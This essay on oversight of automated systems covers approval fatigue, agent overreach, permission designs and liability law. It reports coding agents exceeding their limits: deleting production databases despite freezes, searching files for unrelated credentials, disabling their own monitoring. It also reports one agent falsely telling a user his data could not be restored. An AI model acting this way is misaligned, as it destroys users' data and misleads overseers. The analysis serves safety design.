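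A later study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, found a less consistent pattern. It compared the first two weeks of a four-week trial with the last two, in groups of ten, ten and nine drivers. Two groups became more distracted or drove hands-free more often over time. The third behaved this way from the start, and its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

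That resembles Anthropic's test, in which most people missed the dangerous command even early on. An overseer who looks only for a decline in attention will overlook the people who never paid much attention.

In a separate IIHS study, 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. IIHS reported that many quickly learned the timing of the system's attention reminders. Its president, David Harkey, warned that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. A permission prompt can have the same flaw, since it requires a keystroke and users learn to supply it.

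These samples are small, and watching a road continuously differs from answering occasional questions, so the percentages don't apply to software. But software users can also learn to satisfy a safeguard instead of doing what it was meant to ensure.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units and created a basket worth $444 billion.

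A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without having to read them.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion. Another pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further automatic checks removed $7 billion, and the rest went to a VWAP algorithm to sell over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after entering them. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup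 lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

People did much worse than the automatic limits here. The notices show that Citigroup had built a check that was easy to pass without reading, and the PRA wrote that traders could easily "click through" such alerts. The notices don't establish that this trader had approval fatigue. The PRA's main criticism was that London lacked a hard block on a basket's total value, which would have stopped the whole order. The New York desk had had one since 2013.

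Other people also missed the warnings. A team covering for absent colleagues didn't act on 284 alerts, and a second monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts meant for it. The second team emailed about the trade 20 minutes after the trader canceled it.

The FCA also says that Citigroup raised the setting of an important control, which suspended live orders, when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic. The bank then failed to review whether the new setting was still effective. Raising it was a decision, and perhaps a sensible one in early 2020, but the bank kept it for two years out of habit.

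### Signs an overseer can measure

A team lead, risk manager or user can watch for the same drift in coding agents. No single sign is conclusive, because each can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | What to record | When to worry | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of requests approved, counted separately for reading, editing, deleting and network access | Users approve deletions as readily as reads | The agent proposes few bad actions |
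| Seconds per approval | Time between the prompt and the answer | Long or unusual commands get one second, or answers speed up during a session | The user has seen that exact command before |
| Standing rules | Number of rules, who added them and how much each allows | The list grows every week, or a rule covers an interpreter such as Python | A new project needs new tools |

The time per approval is probably the most revealing of these. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each request. In the Citigroup case, the FCA puts both the 711 warnings and the order at 8:56. Nobody can read 711 warnings in about a minute, and a log of times would have made that obvious even if nobody knew what the trader was thinking.

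The full set of standing rules matters more than the latest addition. An overseer could compare the settings file with last month's copy and ask whether anyone would approve the whole list today. Counting the sessions that start with nearly all checks off also helps, because they produce no prompts and so don't affect the approval rate.

A team that wants stronger evidence could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally show a harmless prompt with dangerous-looking text. If 20 programmers each got one a month, the team would have 60 results after three months. Eight refusals out of 60 would be about the same rate as among Anthropic's testers. Programmers should know that such tests happen, though not when, or they may reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

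All of these measurements depend on records that most developers don't seem to keep. Only 20% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

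## When the system widens its own scope

An agent overreaches when it treats a job as permission for things the person who assigned it never mentioned. A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading has at least answered a question, but an agent that overreaches doesn't ask one. Its scope grows, and no settings file records the change.

### A job taken as permission

In Anthropic's internal incident log, agents widened their own scope after ordinary requests and errors. Besides the agent that took "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on the shared server, the log includes one that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In a third case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to a colleague.

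Each action had some connection to what the user wanted. Deleting branches is a kind of cleaning up, and a working credential would have let the task continue. But a person who wants tidier branches hasn't agreed to lose the copies a whole team relies on. When Anthropic's automated reviewer lets overreach through, it often makes the same mistake of treating something the user said as consent, even though it doesn't cover the damage the action could do.

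Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents from agents that make honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes too far in pursuing it, as in the search for credentials. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Better information would prevent many honest mistakes, but it probably wouldn't stop an agent that already knows the credentials belong to another task.

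Clearer instructions help only up to a point, because users typically state a goal and leave the agent to choose the steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant preparing a report from approved records, which it can process locally or send to an outside service. The user gets the report either way, but only local processing keeps the records inside the company, so a good report doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

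Overreach can affect safeguards as well as data. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (The Register, 2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under a "code and action freeze". The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

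The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database. This was wrong, and he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering it.

Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes, so vague wording can't explain this case. The problem was that the freeze didn't stop the agent's commands from reaching the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode. The separation matters most here because it protects the live data even when an agent ignores its instructions.

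### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

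1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. To do so it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job.
4. It deleted the volume, which held the live database. The backups disappeared with it, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

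Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Abdelwahab agrees in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is plausible, but a language model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it.

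The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its website.

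The agent's search for a token was almost the same behavior as in Anthropic's log, but it did much more damage because of the token it found. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. He says Railway never warned him. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. In effect, the agent's scope was whatever the credentials on that computer allowed, and it seems nobody had ever checked how much access they gave in total.

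### When one agent instructs another

In many systems, an orchestrator now divides a job among subagents, which may start further agents. The scope can grow at each handoff.

Suppose a user tells an orchestrator to get a project ready for release. The orchestrator decides that old branches are in the way and tells a subagent to delete them from the shared server. The user never asked for this. But the subagent receives the orchestrator's message where a user's message would normally be, so the orchestrator's guess looks like an explicit order from a person. A reviewer that checks only the subagent's conversation would see a clear instruction and an action that matches it.

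Anthropic therefore runs its reviewer when the orchestrator delegates the work, while the instruction is still recognizable as an agent's own choice and the reviewer can still block the handoff. The reviewer runs again when the subagent finishes, in case a planted instruction hijacked it, but this second check only attaches a warning to the results, and the subagent may already have deleted something by then.

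*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes a related danger using the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organizations. The term refers to the range of orders that people who accept an authority carry out without much thought. An AI agent similarly tends to comply unless a request breaks a firm rule. In a long chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can pass from one to the next because each finds its own instruction acceptable.

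If each handoff independently had a 5% chance of adding something the user didn't authorize, the chance of at least one addition over four handoffs would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The 5% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

Credentials can also spread along the chain. If a subagent runs in its parent's environment, it may be able to use all the parent's tokens, even if its own job is to read one file. Security researchers have long worried about the "confused deputy", a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. A subagent with its parent's full access and no view of the original request can easily become one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a person,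 keep it within what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegating a subtask should pass on only the strict subset of its permissions that the subtask needs. An orchestrator with access to a whole online drive might give a subagent a read-only token for one folder. The subagent could add restrictions before passing the token on, but it couldn't remove any. The last agent in the chain could then do no more than the first grant allowed, even if the agents misunderstood each other.

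This helps only if the permission itself is specific. PocketOS's token shows what happens when it isn't. The right-hand column below describes a possible token that would have been enough for managing domains.

| What a permission should name | The token the agent found | A token for the actual job |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Everything in the account | One project's web domains |
| Operation | Anything, including deleting volumes | Adding or removing a domain |
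| Limit | None that prevented the deletion | Five changes |
| Expiry | Long-lived | The end of the day |

The row for operations matters most. Abdelwahab lists Railway tokens that cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment, so they mainly limit where a program can act. Even a token limited to PocketOS's live environment could presumably have deleted the volume. Crane asks for tokens that also limit which operations a program can perform.

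*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) shows how a company could add such limits to its existing access rules. In this system, a grant can expire after ten seconds or let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, and grants must get narrower along the chain. Ibrahim and Li proved that the added rules preserve the company's existing ones and measured how much the extra checks slow down large synthetic models of an access system. They didn't test whether live agents overreach less with these limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal without experiments.

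A token whose permissions can only be narrowed still needs an initial scope, and Zhou and Zhang point out that in some systems a language model chooses it by matching permissions to the task. The cryptography stops later agents from widening that scope, but it can't correct an initial scope that was too wide. Narrowing each permission also doesn't prevent harmful combinations of permissions, which Surapani and colleagues count among the main unsolved problems.

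### A ceiling that a good record can't raise

It's natural to give an agent more freedom if it performs well for months. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, would allow this only below a ceiling that the user fixes at the start.

Call the ceiling *B*. It is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant. At any time, only part of *B* is active. When the system proposes a new set of active permissions, a separate monitor keeps whatever the proposal and the ceiling have in common:

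active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ *B*

Suppose a user sets a ceiling that allows editing project files, running tests and pushing code to side branches. At first, only editing and testing are active. After a good month, the system proposes adding pushing to side branches and deploying to the live site. The monitor activates pushing but drops deployment, because the ceiling doesn't include it. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling, no matter how many good months follow.

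Zhang and Zhang are this strict for two reasons. First, a good record is evidence of competence, but it doesn't establish that the agent will resist a planted instruction or that a new tool is safe. Second, the record often comes from the agent's own sessions, so the agent would be helping to justify its own promotion. Their position goes further than the statistical worry about short clean records, since even a very long record couldn't raise the ceiling by itself.

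Zhang and Zhang also list the changes that leave a grant in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action is below the ceiling. For example, an agent might get a new model, store something from a web page as a permanent rule or start a subagent. The task can also change. When a job moves from testing code to publishing it, a mistake has new consequences even though the agent is the same. Zhang and Zhang would also put changes to the monitor or the approval policy outside the agent's ordinary authority.

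Their proof that the agent can't exceed the ceiling is a short chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ *B*

The monitor enforces the second link by refusing any request outside the active permissions, and the third follows from the rule above. The first link is an assumption, and it is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice. At PocketOS, a request to delete one volume also made the backups unavailable, so the effects went beyond what was requested. The proof also assumes that every protected action goes through the monitor and that the agent can't alter it. An agent that finds a token in a stray file and contacts the cloud provider directly may bypass the monitor.

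Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often grants go stale or how much overhead their system would add. They suggest replaying tasks while changing one thing about the agent, then counting unauthorized effects, needless suspensions and requests for renewed permission. They also leave open how to choose the ceiling. A high ceiling gives little protection, but a low one keeps interrupting useful work. An agent can still do something unwanted below the ceiling, such as deleting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit.

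### Vague tasks and wide domains

A vague task grant makes overreach more likely because the agent has to fill in what the user left out. A wide domain grant leaves less to fill in. If a user gives an agent standing permission to manage all of a project's branches, deleting some on the shared server is no longer overreach. But the team still loses those branches, and the permission also covers later deletions.

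So a company that counts only unauthorized actions could improve its figures by authorizing more. It would do better to also count harm, whether or not the action was authorized. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season. The loss would be just as bad if the agent had been authorized to delete files.

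Tomašev and colleagues would grant autonomy both by domain and by task. Routine work that is easy to undo could run under standing permissions. In high-stakes settings, an agent would get access only when it needs it and only for the immediate task, sometimes with a person's approval. This seems right for coding agents too, provided that the limits are technical, since Lemkin's freeze failed even though it was clear.

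When a request is vague, the agent could be allowed to search widely but change only what the user approves. If a user asked it to "cancel my job", it would search the cluster freely, show the user the job's number and owner, and ask for permission to cancel only that job. This adds a prompt, and people often approve prompts carelessly, so it makes sense to do this only for actions that are hard to undo. But "cancel job 4172, owned by a colleague" is much easier to judge than a line of code, and a careless approval would still expose only one job.

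## Assigning responsibility at each step

Someone must still be held responsible when a machine causes damage that no person approved. Responsibility can mean paying compensation, facing a criminal charge or losing a permit, and these can fall on different parties after a single accident. As the machine does more, responsibility moves from the driver to a company in the car industry, but stays with the firm in trading. Coding vendors' contracts mostly leave it with the user, even when the vendor's own software has taken over the checking.

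### The driver's share and Tesla's

With a Level 2 system, the person in the driver's seat is responsible for the driving. Both sides in *Benavides v. Tesla* agreed on this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami nevertheless assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash.

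George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the limit, and the car was going 62 mph. It ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

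The evidence against McGee was strong. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The evidence against Tesla concerned what the company had allowed. Its manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. He had also collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

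| Part of the verdict | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages, in total | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | About $86 million, which he won't pay under this verdict |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | About $243 million |

McGee wasn't a defendant (Reuters, 2025). He had already settled a separate case with the victims, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The outcome also depended on who got hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, according to Marquette. In most states, a driver who bears 67% of the fault collects nothing, so the same defects might have cost Tesla nothing if McGee had been injured instead.

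Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the cap applied to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

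*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, makes the case for Tesla. The plaintiffs thought the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was customary in 2019 and that the last could cause crashes when the car reacts to a threat that isn't there. It also warns that carmakers will leave out useful technology if adding one safety feature exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

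That last point is worth taking seriously, but the one about custom is weaker. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention, since 2017. One carmaker's practice isn't an industry custom, though it shows that two of the three features were feasible.

The plaintiffs' weakest point was causation. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and that blocking it on that road wouldn't have stopped him pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent. The 23 strikeouts are probably the best reason to still give Tesla a share of the responsibility, because the company had a record of McGee not doing the job Autopilot depended on.

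### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would settle in advance much of what the Miami jury had to decide. The government must authorize a car before it may drive itself, and every authorization needs an "authorised self-driving entity". This company, typically the maker or software developer, has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive safely and legally, and must have a good reputation and sound finances. If the car breaks a traffic law even once, the government has grounds to change, suspend or withdraw the authorization.

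The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system drives. That person commits no offense through the way the car is driven, but the immunity can end after the car issues a transition demand, meaning a request to take over by a deadline. The Act sets no number of seconds. Suppose a car gives its user ten:

1. Before the request, the car speeds. The user has committed no offense.
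2. During the ten seconds, the car runs a red light. The user is still immune, and the company should have ensured that the car kept driving legally.
3. The user takes the wheel after eight seconds, too late to avoid an illegal maneuver the car has begun. The user is protected if they drive as a careful and competent driver would.
4. The ten seconds pass and the user hasn't responded. The immunity ends, and the law treats the user as an ordinary driver.

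The last step has an exception. The car must deal safely with a user who doesn't take over, and if an offense results from its failure to do so, the user keeps the immunity. A user who has fainted therefore isn't responsible if the car carries on through a red light. The user only has to produce enough evidence to raise this exception, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

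The UK Parliament left some duties with the user throughout. Immunity doesn't cover the user's condition or qualifications, unpaid tolls, or leaving the car badly parked. It also doesn't cover someone who tampers with the car to use the feature where it isn't authorized. But it still protects a user who couldn't reasonably have known that the government had suspended the authorization.

When nobody is in charge inside the car, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems, while the self-driving entity stays responsible for the car's ability to drive. These rules cover offenses and regulation, but compensation follows a separate 2018 law. Under that law, the insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a listed self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

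Most of the scheme isn't in force yet, including the immunity.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| May 15, 2026 | Permits for driverless taxi- and bus-like services become available |
| September 9, 2026 | Consultation closes on the principles for judging whether a car is safe enough |
| January 7, 2027 | Limits on marketing terms take effect |
| Second half of 2027 | Government's target for the full Act |

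The first three dates come from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), and the Department for Transport announced the target in June 2025. The marketing limits address a complaint from the Tesla trial, that a product's name can mislead people about who is driving. Companies won't be able to market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless it is officially listed or authorized. "Autopilot" isn't a protected term, though a wider offense of misleading users could cover it.

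In the meantime, London's first robotaxis, which Uber and the British company Wayve opened to paying passengers on September 3, 2026, each have a licensed driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the companies licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver stays legally responsible even while the software drives. Nobody had completed even the first stage of London's driverless permit process. The drivers are in much the same legal position as McGee, although they are trained and it is their job to pay attention.

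### A traffic notice for the company

For most of the years that driverless cars have been on California's roads, police couldn't ticket them for traffic violations because a ticket needed a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go.

Since July 2026, police can issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic law with its automated system engaged. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. The notice isn't a fine, so a company whose car speeds pays less than a speeding human driver.

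This is less lenient than it sounds, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to Waymo. A ticket is meant to change one driver's behavior, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one illegal U-turn is evidence about how thousands of other cars will behave. The notice gives that evidence to the DMV, which can restrict the company's permit. The DMV's decision in November to bar Waymo from the state's freeways was a much heavier penalty than any traffic fine. However, an officer's notice has little effect unless the DMV follows up.

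### Trading firms keep the responsibility

A trading firm is responsible for its orders whether a person or an algorithm placed them. The main US rule on this is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

Before the SEC adopted the rule in 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Now the broker has to put every order through its own controls. These controls must enforce credit or capital limits and reject orders that have an abnormal price or size or look like accidental duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over them.

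If a hedge fund's algorithm sends orders through a large bank, the bank can't rely on the fund's assurance that it has limits of its own. The bank may let a customer run certain regulatory checks only if that customer is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better. This arrangement requires a written contract and doesn't extend to the financial limits, and the bank remains responsible if the checks fail.

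The broker must review its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule, which gives the executive a reason to ask what the algorithms are doing. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing an algorithmic strategy, or for significantly changing it, to register as securities traders. Each strategy therefore has a named person responsible for it, even if that person never places an order.

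This arrangement stays the same as the algorithm becomes more autonomous. A program that splits one order into smaller ones and a program that picks its own stocks pass through the same controls, and the firm is responsible for both. The rule only requires controls to be reasonably designed, so a failure isn't automatically a violation. But the SEC has enforced it, starting with Knight Capital in 2013. The EU's regulation on algorithmic trading likewise keeps a firm fully responsible when it buys its software from someone else.

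British regulators took a similar approach to Citigroup's $444 billion typing error, fining the firm for failures in its controls rather than blaming only the trader.

Responsibility is easier to assign in trading than in most cases because the firm is licensed, has capital, keeps records of every order and usually suffers the first loss itself. These rules also protect the market more than the client. A pension fund that chooses an aggressive setting and gets poor prices will probably bear the loss unless the broker breached its contract or its duty to seek good execution.

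### What coding vendors ask of users

Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code makes the user responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. OpenAI similarly tells users in its terms to evaluate what its models produce, with human review where appropriate. Both companies also capped their liability in the 2025 versions of their consumer terms, OpenAI at the greater of $100 and a year's payments, and Anthropic at the greater of $100 and six months' payments.

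This division of labor makes sense in Manual mode, where the user sees each action before it runs and knows which database matters and whether there is a backup.

Holding the user responsible makes less sense in auto mode, which Anthropic chose as the default. When the automated reviewer approves a command, the user has no chance to review it first. The user's remaining choice is which mode to use, and many users never made that choice. They can still keep backups and restrict credentials, which helps somewhat, but they can't inspect or repair the reviewer's judgment.

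Vendors accept risk when customers insist. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Vendors would find it harder to price a similar promise to cover the damage when a reviewer approves an obviously destructive command, because they can't tell how much each customer's data is worth. They could still offer to cover the damage up to a fixed amount for customers who keep backups.

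### Amazon and "user error"

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had played a part in a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and the agent decided to delete the environment and recreate it. According to the newspaper, the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that was usually required, and Kiro had used their access permissions. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

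Amazon publicly disputed this. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, since a person or any other developer tool could have done the same. It said that Kiro asks for authorization before acting by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The outage had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage of its cloud services. It then introduced safeguards that included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

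The two accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly in how they label them. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but few would have chosen to, and a person about to delete a live system has several chances to reconsider. The permissions had been adequate, or at least hadn't caused this outage, when the people using them were reluctant to do something drastic, but they needed to be tighter once an agent could use them.

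"User error" is also an odd label here, because Amazon made the tool, employed the user and set the permissions. The newspaper reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. It hardly matters to a customer which part of Amazon was at fault. If the same thing happened at a small company that had bought Kiro, calling it user error would shift the whole loss from the vendor to the buyer. The new peer review suggests that Amazon saw more to fix than one engineer's mistake.

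### California's AB 316 and Europe's liability directive

In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

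AB 316 keeps responsibility among people and companies but doesn't decide which of them should bear it. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was partly at fault. If a car rental firm in California had sued PocketOS over its lost bookings, PocketOS couldn't have argued that the agent acted by itself, but it could have pointed to the access token that Railway issued.

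The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for the harms it covers, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Several parts of the directive suit systems that change after sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect didn't exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from a missing safety update. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one where it is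 likely. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

The exclusions matter a great deal for coding agents:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car's defective software injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A personal assistant destroys someone's family photos | Yes, if the software was defective |
| A coding agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because only individuals can claim and professional data is excluded |
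| A trading program loses money without damaging anything else | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| A volunteer's free, open-source program has a defect | No, if the program was supplied outside a commercial activity |

The directive would not have covered PocketOS or Lemkin's project, even in Europe. Contracts written by the vendor therefore still govern the losses that coding agents are most likely to cause.

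### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Some philosophers think contracts alone can't resolve the difficulty. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behavior and can control it. This works for a machine that follows fixed instructions, but one that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either, although there is nobody else to blame. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas about responsibility don't cover everything they do.

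PocketOS looks like an example, since nobody involved seems to have wanted the agent to delete the database.

Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that such machines rarely act independently in the relevant sense. They pursue goals people give them, and people can monitor, stop or change them. The human is more like a manager than a bystander, and managers are responsible for some things they didn't foresee in detail. Tigard (2021) rejects the gap more directly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to handle these cases.

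Matthias also seems to require too much foresight before holding someone responsible. A dog owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite. Likewise, nobody could have predicted that this agent would delete this volume on April 24, but agents that go looking for credentials were already a known problem, since Anthropic had published an example a month earlier. As incidents accumulate, "nobody could have known" becomes a worse excuse. The argument still has some force for new kinds of failure, but even then the law can require someone to pay without claiming that they deserve blame.

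Elish (2019) worries about the opposite mistake in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced up, and the pilots had to take over a difficult situation with little warning.

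A later outcome fits her description well. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided there was no basis to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The nearest human is sometimes really at fault. Investigators found that the Uber driver had been looking at a phone, and McGee had taken his eyes off the road to reach for one he had dropped. If the law excused everyone who supervises a machine, supervisors would have less reason to pay attention. The *Benavides* jury avoided that by blaming both Tesla and McGee, and assigned McGee the larger share.

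Elish's point still matters most for jobs that people predictably do badly. In Anthropic's test, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A company that makes this kind of approval its main safeguard, then blames the person who gave it, has created a moral crumple zone, even if unintentionally.

### Should whoever raises the level answer for it?

A simple principle would be that whoever raises a system's autonomy should be responsible for the harm the increase causes. This gives people a reason to think before raising it, and avoids holding users responsible for an increase they never agreed to.

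The principle works best for explicit authorization, where there is a record of who applied and who approved. Even there, it has to be clear which of them is responsible. The California DMV approves a driverless car, but the manufacturer bears the legal consequences if the car hits someone. That seems right, because the company profits from the added autonomy and knows the car best. Officials who personally had to pay for every crash would approve nothing. They should instead have to explain publicly why the evidence was good enough. Inside a company, an administrator who turns on auto mode for a thousand programmers should have to do the same, while the company compensates any customers who are harmed.

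Under this principle, the vendor would be responsible for an increase that comes from a default. But if "the increase" means only harm that the old level would have prevented, that responsibility may be small. In Anthropic's planted-command test, the reviewer allowed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. The vendor would then answer for about 5% of what its reviewer missed, because people would have approved the rest anyway.

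Holding the vendor responsible for all 116 also has a drawback. Under manual approval, 910 of the commands would have run, and the vendor could have blamed the user for every one. A vendor worried about lawsuits would therefore be better off keeping manual approval, even though it is the less effective safeguard. The Chamber of Commerce made the same argument about Tesla, but it is more convincing here because the improvement that would be lost has been measured.

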